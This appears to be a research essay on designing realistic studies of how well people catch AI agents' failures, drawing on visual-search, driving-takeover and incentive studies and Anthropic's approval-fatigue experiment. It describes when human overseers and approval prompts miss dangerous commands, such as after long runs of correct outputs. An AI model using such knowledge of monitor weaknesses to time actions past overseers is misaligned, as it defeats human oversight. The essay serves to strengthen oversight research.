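Most of the relevant experiments come from visual search, where people look for a target in a picture, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. In the standard laboratory task, the target is present half the time. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with breast screening in North America, where three or four women in every thousand have cancer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage screening.

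People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more when targets appear in at most a tenth of the images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport screeners. It also cites studies in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards once these became rare.

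*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews evidence that a higher threshold partly explains why people catch a smaller share of targets when targets are rare. They also raise fewer false alarms, as in the second row of the table above. But they look at fewer of the objects in each picture too, and a higher threshold doesn't explain this, because someone who never looks at an object has no evidence about it to judge. An overseer of an agent might likewise leave web pages unopened and tests unrun. Researchers therefore can't use the formula to convert a catch rate from a study in which half the outputs are wrong into a catch rate for a failure rate of 0.2%.

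However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses when targets were rare, even among novices. The researchers suggest that their task may have been too easy, and signal detection theory makes that plausible. Raising the neutral threshold by one unit lowers the catch rate from 77% to 40% when sensitivity is 1.5, but only from 98% to 84% when sensitivity is 4. An oversight study with obvious planted failures could therefore find that rarity hardly matters, even though it would matter a lot for failures that are harder to see.

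*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which researchers tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. Only one method worked, which was to insert short bursts in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right. It increased both detection and false alarms. A study in which the AI fails half the time and participants see their scores closely resembles one of these bursts. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants met a failure in two tasks out of three and saw their results halfway through, so the study itself may have trained them and produced part of the improvement it measured in the second round.

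All of these search experiments used pictures, and reviewing code or a research report is a different task. Dissanayake and colleagues did not vary the failure rate, so their results can't show whether rarity has the same effect on the oversight of agents. Rarity probably lowers catch rates there too, but we can't estimate by how much from the search experiments.

### Choosing the failure rate and the number of failures

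Matching the AI's workplace failure rate is rarely practical in a laboratory study, because most sessions would end without a failure. At a rate of 0.2%, for example, a participant who reviews 50 actions an hour would encounter one failure every ten hours on average.

A researcher who wants an absolute claim can instead plant a single failure late in the session, after a run of correct outputs. The participant will have seen no earlier failures and will have little reason to expect one. The correct outputs also let the researcher measure how often participants raise false alarms. The disadvantage is that each participant provides only one yes-or-no result. With 36 participants, a catch rate of 28% has a 95% confidence interval from about 16% to 44%. Narrowing the interval to ten percentage points either way can take nearly 100 participants. The next section covers how long the run of correct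 outputs needs to be.

If every participant gets the same planted failure, the result also depends heavily on which failure is chosen. Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks would have given catch rates between 8% and 75%, depending on which was chosen. It is better to collect a set of failures, preferably ones the real system has produced, and assign them to participants at random. The average catch rate then covers the whole set, although there may be too few participants per failure to say much about any one of them.

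Planting several failures per person is cheaper and often good enough for comparing conditions, since participants will come to expect failures in every condition. Researchers should still vary the order and leave correct outputs between the failures. Otherwise, some silent failures will come straight after a visible one, when participants may be unusually alert. Showing ten failures to each of 36 participants doesn't give 360 independent results, because one careful person can account for ten catches.

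A third design would vary the failure rate itself. One group might work with an agent that fails half the time and another with one that fails in 5% of cases, with the same failures planted for both. If the two groups catch similar shares of the failures, rarity may be a minor problem for this kind of work. If the second group catches far fewer, the first group's catch rate can't be used to estimate the rate when failures are rarer still. Neither result gives the catch rate at 0.2%, but the comparison shows how risky it would be to guess. This is the most expensive of the three designs because the second group will need to review many more outputs.

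A bonus for catching failures seems unlikely to make up for an unrealistic failure rate. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but that a target's frequency had more influence than its reward.

### What to tell participants

The briefing can undo a careful choice of failure rate. If participants learn that the researchers have planted errors, they will look for them, however rare they are. Telling participants that the system is flawless, as Gold and colleagues told their drivers, is no better unless real overseers will be told the same. It means lying to participants, who may then catch a smaller share of the errors than overseers would at work.

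The best model for the briefing is usually the training people get for the actual job. If a hospital tells its radiologists that the AI misses small tumours in dense tissue, a study of those radiologists should tell participants so too. Victor's results suggest that such a warning prepares participants for the failure less than researchers may fear. More than a quarter of the drivers crashed even though they had learned about the car's limitations. Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants about the limits of the automatic checks, and most still missed the silent defect in the first round. A general statement that the system makes mistakes probably affects people much less than experiencing a mistake.

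Participants also draw conclusions from things outside the briefing. After every task, Dissanayake and colleagues asked them how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions. Anyone who answers this question once may guess what the study is about and check more carefully on the next task. Such questions can usually wait until the end of the session, though the answers will be less precise because participants must recall several tasks at once.

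A cover task hides the purpose of a study by giving participants something else to think about. Victor and colleagues told their drivers that the study was about how people experience autonomous driving, and disclosed the full purpose after the final interview. They also asked participants not to tell their colleagues until later. Researchers who recruit from one company or university course need this discretion, because one participant who talks can let all the later ones know what to expect. An ethics board must also approve the deception, and people who have learned the purpose can't serve as naive participants again.

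Researchers can often avoid deceiving participants by asking programmers to build a feature with an agent's help, as developers do at work, and recording what happens when the agent makes a mistake. Oversight is then one part of a larger job. This design suits studies of people who use agents to get their own work done, but not studies of full-time reviewers, whose only task is to look for errors. Reviewers who also had to build a feature would have less attention for the agent's output than they have at work, so the study could underestimate their catch rate.

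Whatever the cover task, participants know they are in a study, and this doesn't always make them more careful. Some of the drivers who hit the garbage bag said that it was a controlled test and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. They may have trusted the researchers more than the car. Someone reviewing an agent's actions in a laboratory could likewise assume that nobody would let it delete real files, and so approve actions they would question at work. A low catch rate in a study with a good cover story therefore isn't necessarily more realistic than a higher one.

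### Analysing the first failure and spotting suspicion

A study with several planted failures can still support a cautious absolute claim if the researchers analyse each participant's first failure separately. They should plan this analysis before collecting data and report the later failures as a separate result. Using only first failures loses most of the statistical precision that the extra failures were meant to provide. However, the later failures are weaker evidence about unsuspecting overseers than they seem, because participants may by then have learned to expect failures.

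Visible failures have to count when researchers identify a participant's first failure. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, half of the participants met the blatant defect before the silent one in the first round, so the 28% from that round is not quite a first-failure rate, though it is closer to one than the 51% from the second round. Researchers who want both kinds of failure in the same study could present the silent one first to everybody, but they would then need another group to test whether a visible failure makes people more alert.

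Analysing the first failure doesn't help with participants who suspect a trap from the start. Signal detection theory may help identify them. Suspicion should lower their threshold for rejecting an output, so that they catch more failures but also reject more correct outputs. Learning should raise their sensitivity (d′), so that they catch more failures without rejecting more correct outputs. Suppose participants start by catching 40% of failures and rejecting 4% of correct outputs, which gives a sensitivity of 1.5. If those rates rise to 77% and 23%, sensitivity is still 1.5 and participants have only become warier. If they catch 77% of failures and still reject only 4% of correct outputs, sensitivity has risen to 2.5 and they have become better at the task.

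Dissanayake and colleagues could not separate the two in this way, because they counted an evaluation as effective only if it led participants to fix a planted defect. The tasks in which the AI's output was correct could have provided the missing data. A programmer who suspects a trap may rewrite code that was fine, or spend a long time testing it before approving it. Researchers can record both signs without questioning participants. The time spent on correct outputs is especially useful, because a suspicious person may search hard, find nothing wrong and approve the output, which would not count as a false alarm.

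Researchers should also ask participants what they thought the study was about and when they first suspected it, before revealing its purpose. People who caught the failure have a reason to say they had suspected something, while people who missed it may be embarrassed to admit they had been looking. Excluding everyone who reports suspicion will therefore remove more catches than misses and make the catch rate too low. It is safer to set the exclusion rule in advance and publish the catch rate with and without those who reported suspicion. If the two figures are far apart, the study can support only a range for the catch rate.

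## Setting how long people supervise before a failure

Participants who suspect nothing can still differ from overseers at work, because they are new to the AI system. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). At that pace, someone would use it for about 520 hours in six months, while a participant in a laboratory study may have only one or two hours with a system. Over those hours, overseers can get tired, come to trust the agent, and become better or worse at checking it. These changes happen at different speeds, and some raise the catch rate while others lower it.

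### Tiredness, trust and skill

Tiredness builds up within a session and mostly wears off with rest. It should lower the catch rate, because tired people notice less and are less willing to open another page or run another test.

Checking an AI system's work may be tiring. In *When Help Hurts*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people three Python tasks and compared working without AI to using the same AI model through inline suggestions, a chat or structured prompts. People with the assistant finished faster, found the work less demanding and produced more correct code. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and an index of how much checking people had to do accounted for part of the rise. The index combines failures, the time until the code first compiled, rewriting, pauses and switches. Tired people pause more and make more mistakes, so the index may partly measure fatigue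 rather than its cause. The results concern the quality of the finished code, so they don't show directly that tired participants would catch fewer of the assistant's errors.

Trust can build up over weeks, and a weekend's rest doesn't undo it. Each correct output is a little evidence that the next one will be correct too, so it is reasonable to check a reliable agent less closely over time. Trust can also fall after a failure, and a developer whose agent deleted the wrong folder last month may have read every deletion command carefully since. But if the agent rarely fails, or rarely fails in ways that people notice, the catch rate for silent failures should mostly go down.

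Overseers' skill changes over months. Those who get to know their agent's usual mistakes should catch more of them, but they may also lose practice in the work they have handed over. A programmer who hasn't written a database query for a year may no longer see what is wrong with one.

These changes can offset one another, so no standard correction will make up for a short study. Approval prompts often take little skill to judge, so the loss of attention probably outweighs anything people learn. When people review complicated code, learning could matter as much as trust, at least in the first months.

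### What two driving studies add

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tested the effect of the duration of automated driving with 17 Volvo employees on a test track near Gothenburg. Each followed another car four times through traffic cones set out like roadworks. They drove the first two times by hand, once for practice and once as a baseline, then went through the cones after 4.5 minutes of automated driving and after 14 minutes, in either order. During the automated driving, someone in the back seat secretly steered (a Wizard-of-Oz design) while the participant played a game on a tablet. A takeover request came five to seven seconds before the cones became visible, and participants answered it by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds.

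No one crashed. Takeovers took 2.91 seconds on average after the short stretch and 3.53 after the long one. After the long stretch, four people released the buttons too soon and had to try again, which nobody did after the short one. Without those four, the average after the long stretch was 3.12 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore attribute the delay to unfamiliar buttons rather than fatigue. Someone who used the car every day would soon learn to hold the buttons down, so this part of the delay makes drivers look less ready than they would be in regular use.

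How long the automation had been on hardly affected how people drove through the cones. Their peak accelerations after automated driving were 1.2 to 1.3 times as high as in the baseline. Two earlier simulator studies, using slightly different measures, found increases of about 1.7 times and of two to three times. Pipkorn and colleagues suspect that simulators exaggerate such after-effects, but they can't be sure, because the obstacle in the simulator studies appeared at the same moment as the takeover request, while the drivers on the track had practised the course and had time to get ready before they saw the cones.

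The durations compared may affect the results too. An earlier simulator study also found little difference in driving performance between about 5 and about 20 minutes of automation. Two others, one comparing 10 minutes with 60 and the other 25 with 50, both found worse driving after the longer period. A researcher who finds no difference between two short sessions therefore has not shown that longer ones are harmless.

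In *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026) observed people for longer, in real Dutch traffic jams. Eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a car with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hired driver in front acted as the automation. The sessions averaged 73 minutes. The assessors were free to look away from the road until a takeover request came, but they generally stayed attentive and kept checking their mirrors. They also took control 43 times without a request.

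Bazilinskyy and colleagues rightly regard their participants' watchfulness over the hour as an expert ideal rather than a prediction for average drivers. The participants train driving examiners for a living, and one attributed his alertness to a professional habit. They knew it was a Wizard-of-Oz car, and they had to think aloud, which may have made them more analytical than usual. A request also came about every seven minutes, which left little time for their attention to wander.

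They cite two other on-road studies in which drivers responded faster to takeover requests over the course of several rides. In a third, people new to partial automation reported more side activities as they used it longer, and less discomfort about not watching it closely. Practice may therefore make drivers quicker to respond to a request but less inclined to watch the automation without one. When an AI system fails without an alert, the overseer's loss of watchfulness matters more than faster responses, but a study that measures only responses to alerts would miss that loss and record an improvement.

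### One dangerous command among many prompts

Claude Code's approval prompts give no such alert, because a dangerous command arrives in the same form as a harmless one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) warned of "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes an experiment that seems to support this. Auto mode replaces the prompts with a classifier, an automated check that allows or blocks each action.

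Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. A chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of a single approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

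The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved, and allowed only six that they had refused. The testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

This is close to the single-failure design that the previous section recommended for an absolute claim. With so many testers, the 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is about 12% to 16%. People approved most dangerous commands under these conditions, and that finding holds whatever caused the decline.

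The decline is harder to interpret because the post doesn't give the number of testers in the early and late groups. If every tester belonged to one or the other, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that about 300 were in the late group, and the interval around that group's 5% would run from about 3% to 8%. But there may have been a middle group. If only 40 people encountered the command after 50 prompts, 5% would mean two refusals, with an interval from about 1% to 17%, and chance could explain much of the difference.

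The post also doesn't say whether the researchers chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If it appeared at roughly the same time in every session, testers who clicked through quickly would have answered more prompts by then, so the late group would contain more hasty people. As a hypothetical example, suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hasty testers refuse 4%, however long they have been working. If four-fifths of the early group are careful but only one-sixteenth of the late group are, the early group refuses 17% and the late group 5%, even though nobody has become less attentive.

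Auto mode's flat miss rate helps to rule out the possibility that the late commands were harder to recognise as dangerous, since the classifier would then probably have missed more of them too. The rate provides no evidence about differences between the testers.

Even if individual testers did refuse less as they went on, we would need their false alarm rate to know why, and the post doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands. If they refused 5% of these early on and 1% later, then by the signal detection calculation in the previous section, their sensitivity stayed at about 0.7 and they only became more reluctant to refuse anything. If they refused 2% throughout, their sensitivity fell from 1.1 to 0.4, meaning they became worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. A firm could respond to a change in reluctance by showing fewer harmless prompts, so that a prompt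 becomes a reason for suspicion again. It might respond to a loss of sensitivity with breaks, or with prompts that make the danger easier to see.

The decline could also reflect both tiredness and trust. Fifty harmless prompts take time to work through, and they also teach testers that prompts in this study are harmless. The post measures exposure in prompts rather than minutes, so its results can't separate the two effects. Researchers could give some testers a break just before a late dangerous command. If their refusal rate recovered, tiredness would be the likelier cause, although a break can also interrupt a habit of clicking.

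Anthropic develops auto mode, the automated alternative, and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the vendor, not Anthropic, recorded the approvals. But Anthropic chose the commands and the tasks, and the post leaves out details that would show whether those choices put the testers at a disadvantage. The post also gives no false-alarm rate for auto mode in these sessions, so auto mode may have blocked many harmless commands to reach the 89%. Willison, an independent developer, finds it convincing that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but he wants independent confirmation of the post's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

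The claim that auto mode caught far more of these commands than people did is therefore much safer than any figure for people's own catch rate. It holds whether we compare auto mode's 89% with 17% or with 5%. The 13.6% is harder to apply to people at work, because their catch rate depends on how many prompts they have already seen, and the 13.6% is an average over sessions of unstated length. A firm whose developers approve hundreds of commands a day has some reason to fear a lower rate, but it can't assume that its rate is 5%.

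### Why experienced users can mislead

Comparing new and experienced users seems to be an inexpensive way to study months of exposure, and Anthropic published such a comparison in February 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also stopped the agent while it was working more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message.

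These figures compare users at different levels of experience, and not everyone who tries a tool goes on to use it 750 times. They therefore don't establish that a typical user starts by approving every action and gradually learns to let the agent run and step in when necessary. Suppose 100 people sign up, of whom 20 always use auto-approval and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 20 of the 80 are still there after 750 sessions, the share using auto-approval has risen from 20% to 43%, although no individual has changed their behaviour. This could happen if people who disliked being interrupted by prompts, or whose work suited an agent, were more likely to keep using the tool.

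This kind of selection was certainly possible. According to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's analysis, the auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication must have averaged about five a day. The repost also notes that manual approval was the default setting, so some of the rise may come from people finding the setting they would have preferred from the start. That is a change in behaviour but not necessarily in trust.

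The agent and the work were changing too. Anthropic found in a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions that the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Experienced users' later sessions came, on average, later in the period than their first ones, so by then they may have been using a better model for different tasks.

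Another problem with the interruption figures is that turns can differ in length. Anthropic found that a prompt from someone it rated a novice at the task led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. These ratings concern knowledge of the task rather than experience with Claude Code, but they show how interruptions could rise per turn while falling per action. For example, if new users interrupted 5% of turns and each turn had 5 actions, they would interrupt once per 100 actions. If experienced users interrupted 9% of turns and each turn had 12 actions, they would interrupt 0.75 times per 100 actions.

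People can also correct an agent after it finishes instead of interrupting it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses coding sessions by real users, found that people interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with it. But they corrected it after about 46% of prompts, once it had finished. A user who interrupts less may have switched to correcting the agent afterwards. Neither figure measures how many failures users missed.

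If researchers followed the same people from their first session and analyzed only those who stayed throughout, they would not mistake differences in who stays for effects of experience. Comparing people who joined in different months would help separate the effects of experience from those of improvements in the product. These analyses would show how supervision habits change, which is useful for designing a realistic study. To estimate a catch rate, researchers would still need to know which of the agent's actions were failures.

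### Choosing how to add exposure

The simplest remedy is a longer session, which gives participants time to get tired and, if the AI keeps being right, to relax. But extending a study of 100 people from one hour to four adds 300 paid hours without adding any planted failures. Fewer people will volunteer, and those who do may be unusually patient. A longer session also can't reproduce trust that builds over weeks.

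A long, unbroken session can make participants more tired than the job would. Employees get up, answer messages and go to meetings, so the study should allow the breaks they would normally take. Few coding agents have needed hours of unbroken watching. In the Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat*, 99.9% of turns ended within 55 minutes. Watching a single run for four hours would have been a poor imitation of the work these users did, though that may change as agents take on longer tasks.

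When the session is long enough, researchers should randomly assign when each participant encounters the failure. They could place a dangerous command after 10 prompts for one group and after 60 for another. If the true refusal rates were 17% and 5%, about 105 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Everyone, including the early group, should work through at least 60 prompts, and the analysis should exclude anyone who stops sooner. Otherwise the late group would include only people who stayed, which is the same selection problem as in the usage data.

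Several sessions spread over weeks better match how trust develops. They also give participants time to learn the interface, so the catch rate no longer depends on how well they handle unfamiliar controls, such as a button they must hold down. Fan and colleagues included only a small check the next day. The main drawback is dropout. If 15% of participants leave between each of four weekly sessions, only 61 of every 100 will reach the last one, and they are probably more conscientious than those who left.

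Each participant can encounter a first failure only once, so researchers need separate groups, again assigned at random, to compare first failures in week one and week four. Everyone has to attend all four sessions, even those whose failure came in the first, to keep the groups comparable. Four hours over a month is still far less than 20 hours a week. Participants could use the agent for their own work between sessions, but then they would encounter failures that the researchers hadn't planted or recorded.

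People who already use the tool at work have built up trust and skill over months, so the study needs no laboratory time to develop them. They are harder to find than newcomers and must be paid more. Because they are also the people who stayed, their catch rate doesn't predict how today's newcomers will do in six months. Studying them may suit a firm that wants to know about its present staff, but it can't show whether experience caused the result, because the researchers didn't decide who became experienced.

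Experienced users who run a tool with full auto-approval at work never see an approval prompt, so a laboratory that shows them one is measuring a check that no longer exists in their job. Suppose 40% of a firm's agent sessions run with full auto-approval, and users catch 20% of failures at prompts in the rest. If failures are equally common in both kinds of session, users catch only 12% of all failures at prompts. Researchers should ask participants how they normally configure the tool, or look at their settings, and let them work that way in the study.

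The last option, which researchers can combine with any of the others, is to have participants review a realistic run of correct work before the failure. The length needed depends on the task. At the 0.2% failure rate from the earlier examples, 50 actions in a row will all be correct about nine times out of ten. A run of 50 correct prompts is therefore common, and Anthropic's figures suggest that a much shorter run could inflate the catch rate. But at five minutes each, 50 correct research reports would take more than four hours to review before the participant reached the failure.

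Where a full run is too expensive, researchers can assign participants to runs of different lengths, such as 5, 20 and 60 items. If the catch rate levels off between 20 and 60, a longer run would probably make little difference within a session. If the catch rate is still falling at 60, the rate at that point is better treated as an optimistic estimate for people further into their shift. Even a long flawless run doesn't reproduce an overseer's history with an agent, which usually includes some failures they caught and some they learned about too late.

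If a deployer can afford only one study, the best design is usually to recruit its own experienced users, keep their normal settings and breaks, and place one failure at a random point in a session as long as their usual stretch of work. The result applies to people with that much experience, so the researchers should report how many weeks participants had used the tool, how long they had been working that day and how many correct items they had just seen. New staff need a separate estimate. So do the same users after a major update to the agent, because some of what they have learned about its mistakes may no longer be true.

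## Giving participants something to lose

Even experienced users working with their normal settings know that an agent's mistakes in a study will have no consequences for them. One participant in Dissanayake and colleagues' study called the coding tasks low stakes, and Anthropic's testers worked outside their own codebases. Researchers can add stakes, but they first need to know whether the lack of stakes raises or lowers the catch rate.

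Participants whose errors harm nobody may check less than a professional would. But the laboratory also removes the usual reasons for not checking. A developer who spends ten minutes checking one of an agent's changes has ten minutes less for everything else that day, while a participant often has nothing else to do until the session ends. This may be why some of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants checked more than they normally would.

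Participants in laboratory studies of oversight lose nothing by missing an error, which lowers the catch rate, and nothing by taking their time, which raises it. Fixing only one of these problems can make a study less realistic. For example, a large bonus for every caught error, with unlimited time to look, could produce more careful checking than a real job would.

### Being able to take over and wanting to

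Takeover researchers know this problem too. TRL (2021), a British transport research organisation, notes that people trust automated driving systems highly, but most studies tested this in simulators, where participants faced no risk. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a recent simulator study, lists perceived risk and emotional engagement among the influences researchers should examine in more natural driving. Simulators are still informative, since research cited in *How to Design Valid Simulator Studies* indicates that behaviour in them predicts real driving to a considerable degree.

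In *Die Übernahmeleistung des Fahrers im hochautomatisierten Fahren*, a German dissertation on takeover performance, Befelein (2023) separated the effort of interrupting another activity from the wish to continue it. In one simulator experiment, drivers used a tablet either to play Tetris, with encouragement to score highly, or to colour in pictures in an app for small children. When asked to take over, they sometimes only had to pause the game and put the tablet down. At other times they had to pause it and shut the tablet in a lidded box on the passenger seat. The request came six seconds before the car reached the limit of its automation in a bend, with another car alongside.

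Drivers who only had to put the tablet down took hold of the wheel after an average of 3.4 seconds with Tetris and 4.1 with the colouring app. With the box, these times rose to 6.4 and 5.8 seconds. The choice of app made no difference overall (p = 0.976), but the box delayed Tetris players by 3.0 seconds and colouring-app users by only 1.7 (p = 0.045). On average, Tetris players who had to use the box touched the wheel too late. This interaction suggests that motivation matters most when stopping takes effort, though the evidence for it is thin and the two apps differ in more than their appeal.

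The same may be true of people who oversee AI. If one click exposes an error, participants may click whether or not anything is at stake. They have more reason to skip a two-minute test, particularly if they would rather be doing something else.

### When checking is worth the effort

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe this choice with a simple model. A person can accept the AI's answer or work out their own. They receive a reward γ if the final answer is right and lose β if it is wrong, and working it out costs them effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability *P*(AI) and the person with probability *P*(H), someone who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer whenever

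*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(H) − λ/(γ + β).

For example, someone who is right 90% of the time should accept the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time if avoiding the effort of working it out is worth more to them than a tenth of what depends on the answer. People can therefore rely too much on an AI without trusting it too much. Higher stakes reduce this problem, but it disappears only when people don't mind the effort at all.

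A hypothetical payment scheme shows how large the stakes may need to be. Participants review an AI system's outputs for a flat fee per output and may leave when they finish. They could earn £12 an hour elsewhere, so a two-minute check costs them 40p in lost earnings. The AI is right 95% of the time. A check catches 80% of its errors and never leads participants to reject a correct output. The researchers also pay 50p for each error caught and deduct 10p for each correct output rejected.

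A check catches an error 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.8), so the 50p bonus is worth 2p per check on average. Participants motivated by money wouldn't spend 40p worth of time to earn 2p. For them to break even, the bonus would have to be £10 (40p ÷ 0.04). But if the researchers raise only the bonus, participants can earn money by rejecting everything unread.

| Bonus per caught error | Deduction per false alarm | Accept everything | Reject everything | Check everything |
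|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50p | 10p | 0p | −7p | −38p |
| £12 | 10p | 0p | +50.5p | +8p |
| £12 | £1 | 0p | −35p | +8p |

The last three columns give the average gain or loss per output, excluding the flat fee and counting checking time as a cost. Checking is the best policy only in the bottom row. The researchers could also pay £4 for a caught error and deduct £8 for a missed one, since participants' incentive to check depends on the £12 difference between the two.

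Such amounts soon become impractical. At a failure rate of 0.2%, the break-even bonus is £250. It falls to £2.50 if the AI fails 20% of the time, but then participants learn to expect failures. Shortening each check to 30 seconds also reduces it to £2.50, though the task may then no longer resemble the job.

Participants who have to stay for a fixed hour with nothing else to do lose no earnings by checking. Even a 50p bonus may then make checking worthwhile, unless they find it too tedious. A researcher can therefore change participants' best policy by letting them leave early, without changing the bonus.

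Real participants don't follow this calculation closely. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, for example, usually checked more than they had to. The calculation shows whether a payment scheme discourages the behaviour the study is supposed to measure, but it can't predict a catch rate.

### What happened when researchers changed the pay

Holstein and colleagues tested their model with 180 people from the online platform Prolific. Participants had five minutes to classify 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's label and its confidence, then either accepted the label or moved to another screen to choose for themselves. Everyone received a fixed £1 and could earn up to £1.80 more under one of three payment schemes, each with 60 people.

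- The baseline group received 6p for every correct answer, however they arrived at it.
- The flat-bonus group received 3p for a correct answer and another 3p if they had chosen it themselves.
- The targeted-bonus group received 3p for a correct answer and another 6p if they had chosen it themselves and the AI's confidence was below 50%.

Both bonuses reduced how often people accepted the AI's label outright, from 51% of images in the baseline group to 13% with the flat bonus and 20% with the targeted one. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 64.3% in the baseline group, 63.2% with the flat bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. The closest this experiment came to having people catch failures was having them classify images that people usually classify better than the AI. Accuracy on those images was 49.9% in the baseline group, 48.2% with the flat bonus and 57.3% with the targeted one.

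Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant, but this is doubtful. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations, which with 60 people per group would normally give a t-value of about 0.5, far below the 5.04 they report. Their method of weighting participants seems to have made the data look more precise than they are. Even the 7.4-point gain on the images where people do better has an effect size of only 0.25, which groups of this size can't reliably distinguish from chance. The fall in acceptance is large enough to distinguish from chance despite this problem.

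Part of that fall was nominal, because participants could collect the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's label anyway, and some admitted doing so. With the flat bonus, they chose to solve the image themselves but gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the baseline group. Some of these matches must be honest agreement. But a researcher who pays people for opening a log or running a test should expect some of them to do it without looking at the result.

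In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked whether higher stakes lead people to rely on an AI more sensibly. Participants examined "X-rays" of Blockies, virtual creatures made of eight blocks, for an invented disease defined by at least two symptoms. After a tutorial and practice, they diagnosed 40 creatures alone and then the same 40, in a different order, with an AI's recommendations. The AI was wrong about 12 of them.

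In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants expected a bonus of £1.50, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, its treatment was invasive and the screen displayed a warning. These participants expected £4.50, but the bonus would start to shrink below 90% accuracy and reach zero at 75%. A participant in this group who accepted every AI recommendation would have been right 70% of the time and earned no bonus.

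Johnson recruited 60 people through Prolific and analysed 52 of them, 24 with low stakes and 28 with raised stakes. Johnson excluded seven of the other eight for low engagement. This is awkward in a study of motivation, because raising the stakes might have changed the behaviour of the least motivated people in particular.

| Johnson's hypothesis for raised stakes | Result |
|---|---|
| Higher accuracy | No significant difference |
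| Less overreliance (fewer wrong diagnoses when the AI was wrong) | More overreliance (r = 0.27) |
| More time per diagnosis | More time with AI support (d = 0.44) |
| Less trust in the AI | No significant difference (median 3.38 in both groups) |

Participants with more to lose seem to have taken longer and followed more of the AI's wrong advice. Both findings are weakly supported. The difference in overreliance barely reaches statistical significance. Johnson reports that the time difference is also significant, but an effect size of 0.44 in groups this small would normally give a p-value of about 0.12.

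A further analysis covered cases in which participants first made the right diagnosis alone and then saw the AI recommend the wrong one. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer was associated with about three times the odds of keeping the right answer. Johnson concludes that people under raised stakes deferred to wrong advice more as they took longer. But the published coefficients suggest that extra time made almost no difference in the raised-stakes group (3.09 × 0.32 gives an odds ratio of about 1).

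Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of their own judgment may defer to the AI under pressure, perhaps because this lets them share the responsibility. If so, high stakes at work could lower the catch rate for errors that are hard to recognise. The result may not extend to overseeing agents. All the evidence about a Blocky was already on the screen, so participants who tried harder could only look at it for longer. People who oversee an agent can often open a source or run a test that settles the matter, and stakes may help more when extra effort produces new evidence.

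We also can't be sure how strongly participants felt the stakes. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of 5 out of 5. Because the low-stakes group was already at the top of the scale, the question could hardly have detected a higher rating in the high-stakes group.

### How studies set and report payment

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI's help. Of these, 83 mention a base payment, 52 mention a bonus and eight don't mention payment. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts. In 36 papers they used incentives for a particular purpose, mostly to make the experiment more realistic, but only 12 discuss how the incentives may have affected the results. Where researchers deliberately varied the rewards, some found an effect and others didn't.

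Kaur and colleagues recommend deciding what the payment is for before setting a fair base rate and designing any bonus. They then recommend asking participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them, and considering whether the scheme had side effects. For one study of trip planning, they suggest paying for accuracy only when the AI is wrong. That would be risky in an oversight study, because participants could collect the reward by rejecting everything, as in the middle row of the table of invented payments.

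They also provide a reporting template that covers the purpose of the scheme, the base rate, the average and median pay, the maximum bonus and the rule for earning it. An oversight study should add what a false alarm cost and whether participants could leave early. Without these two facts, readers can't work out which policy paid best.

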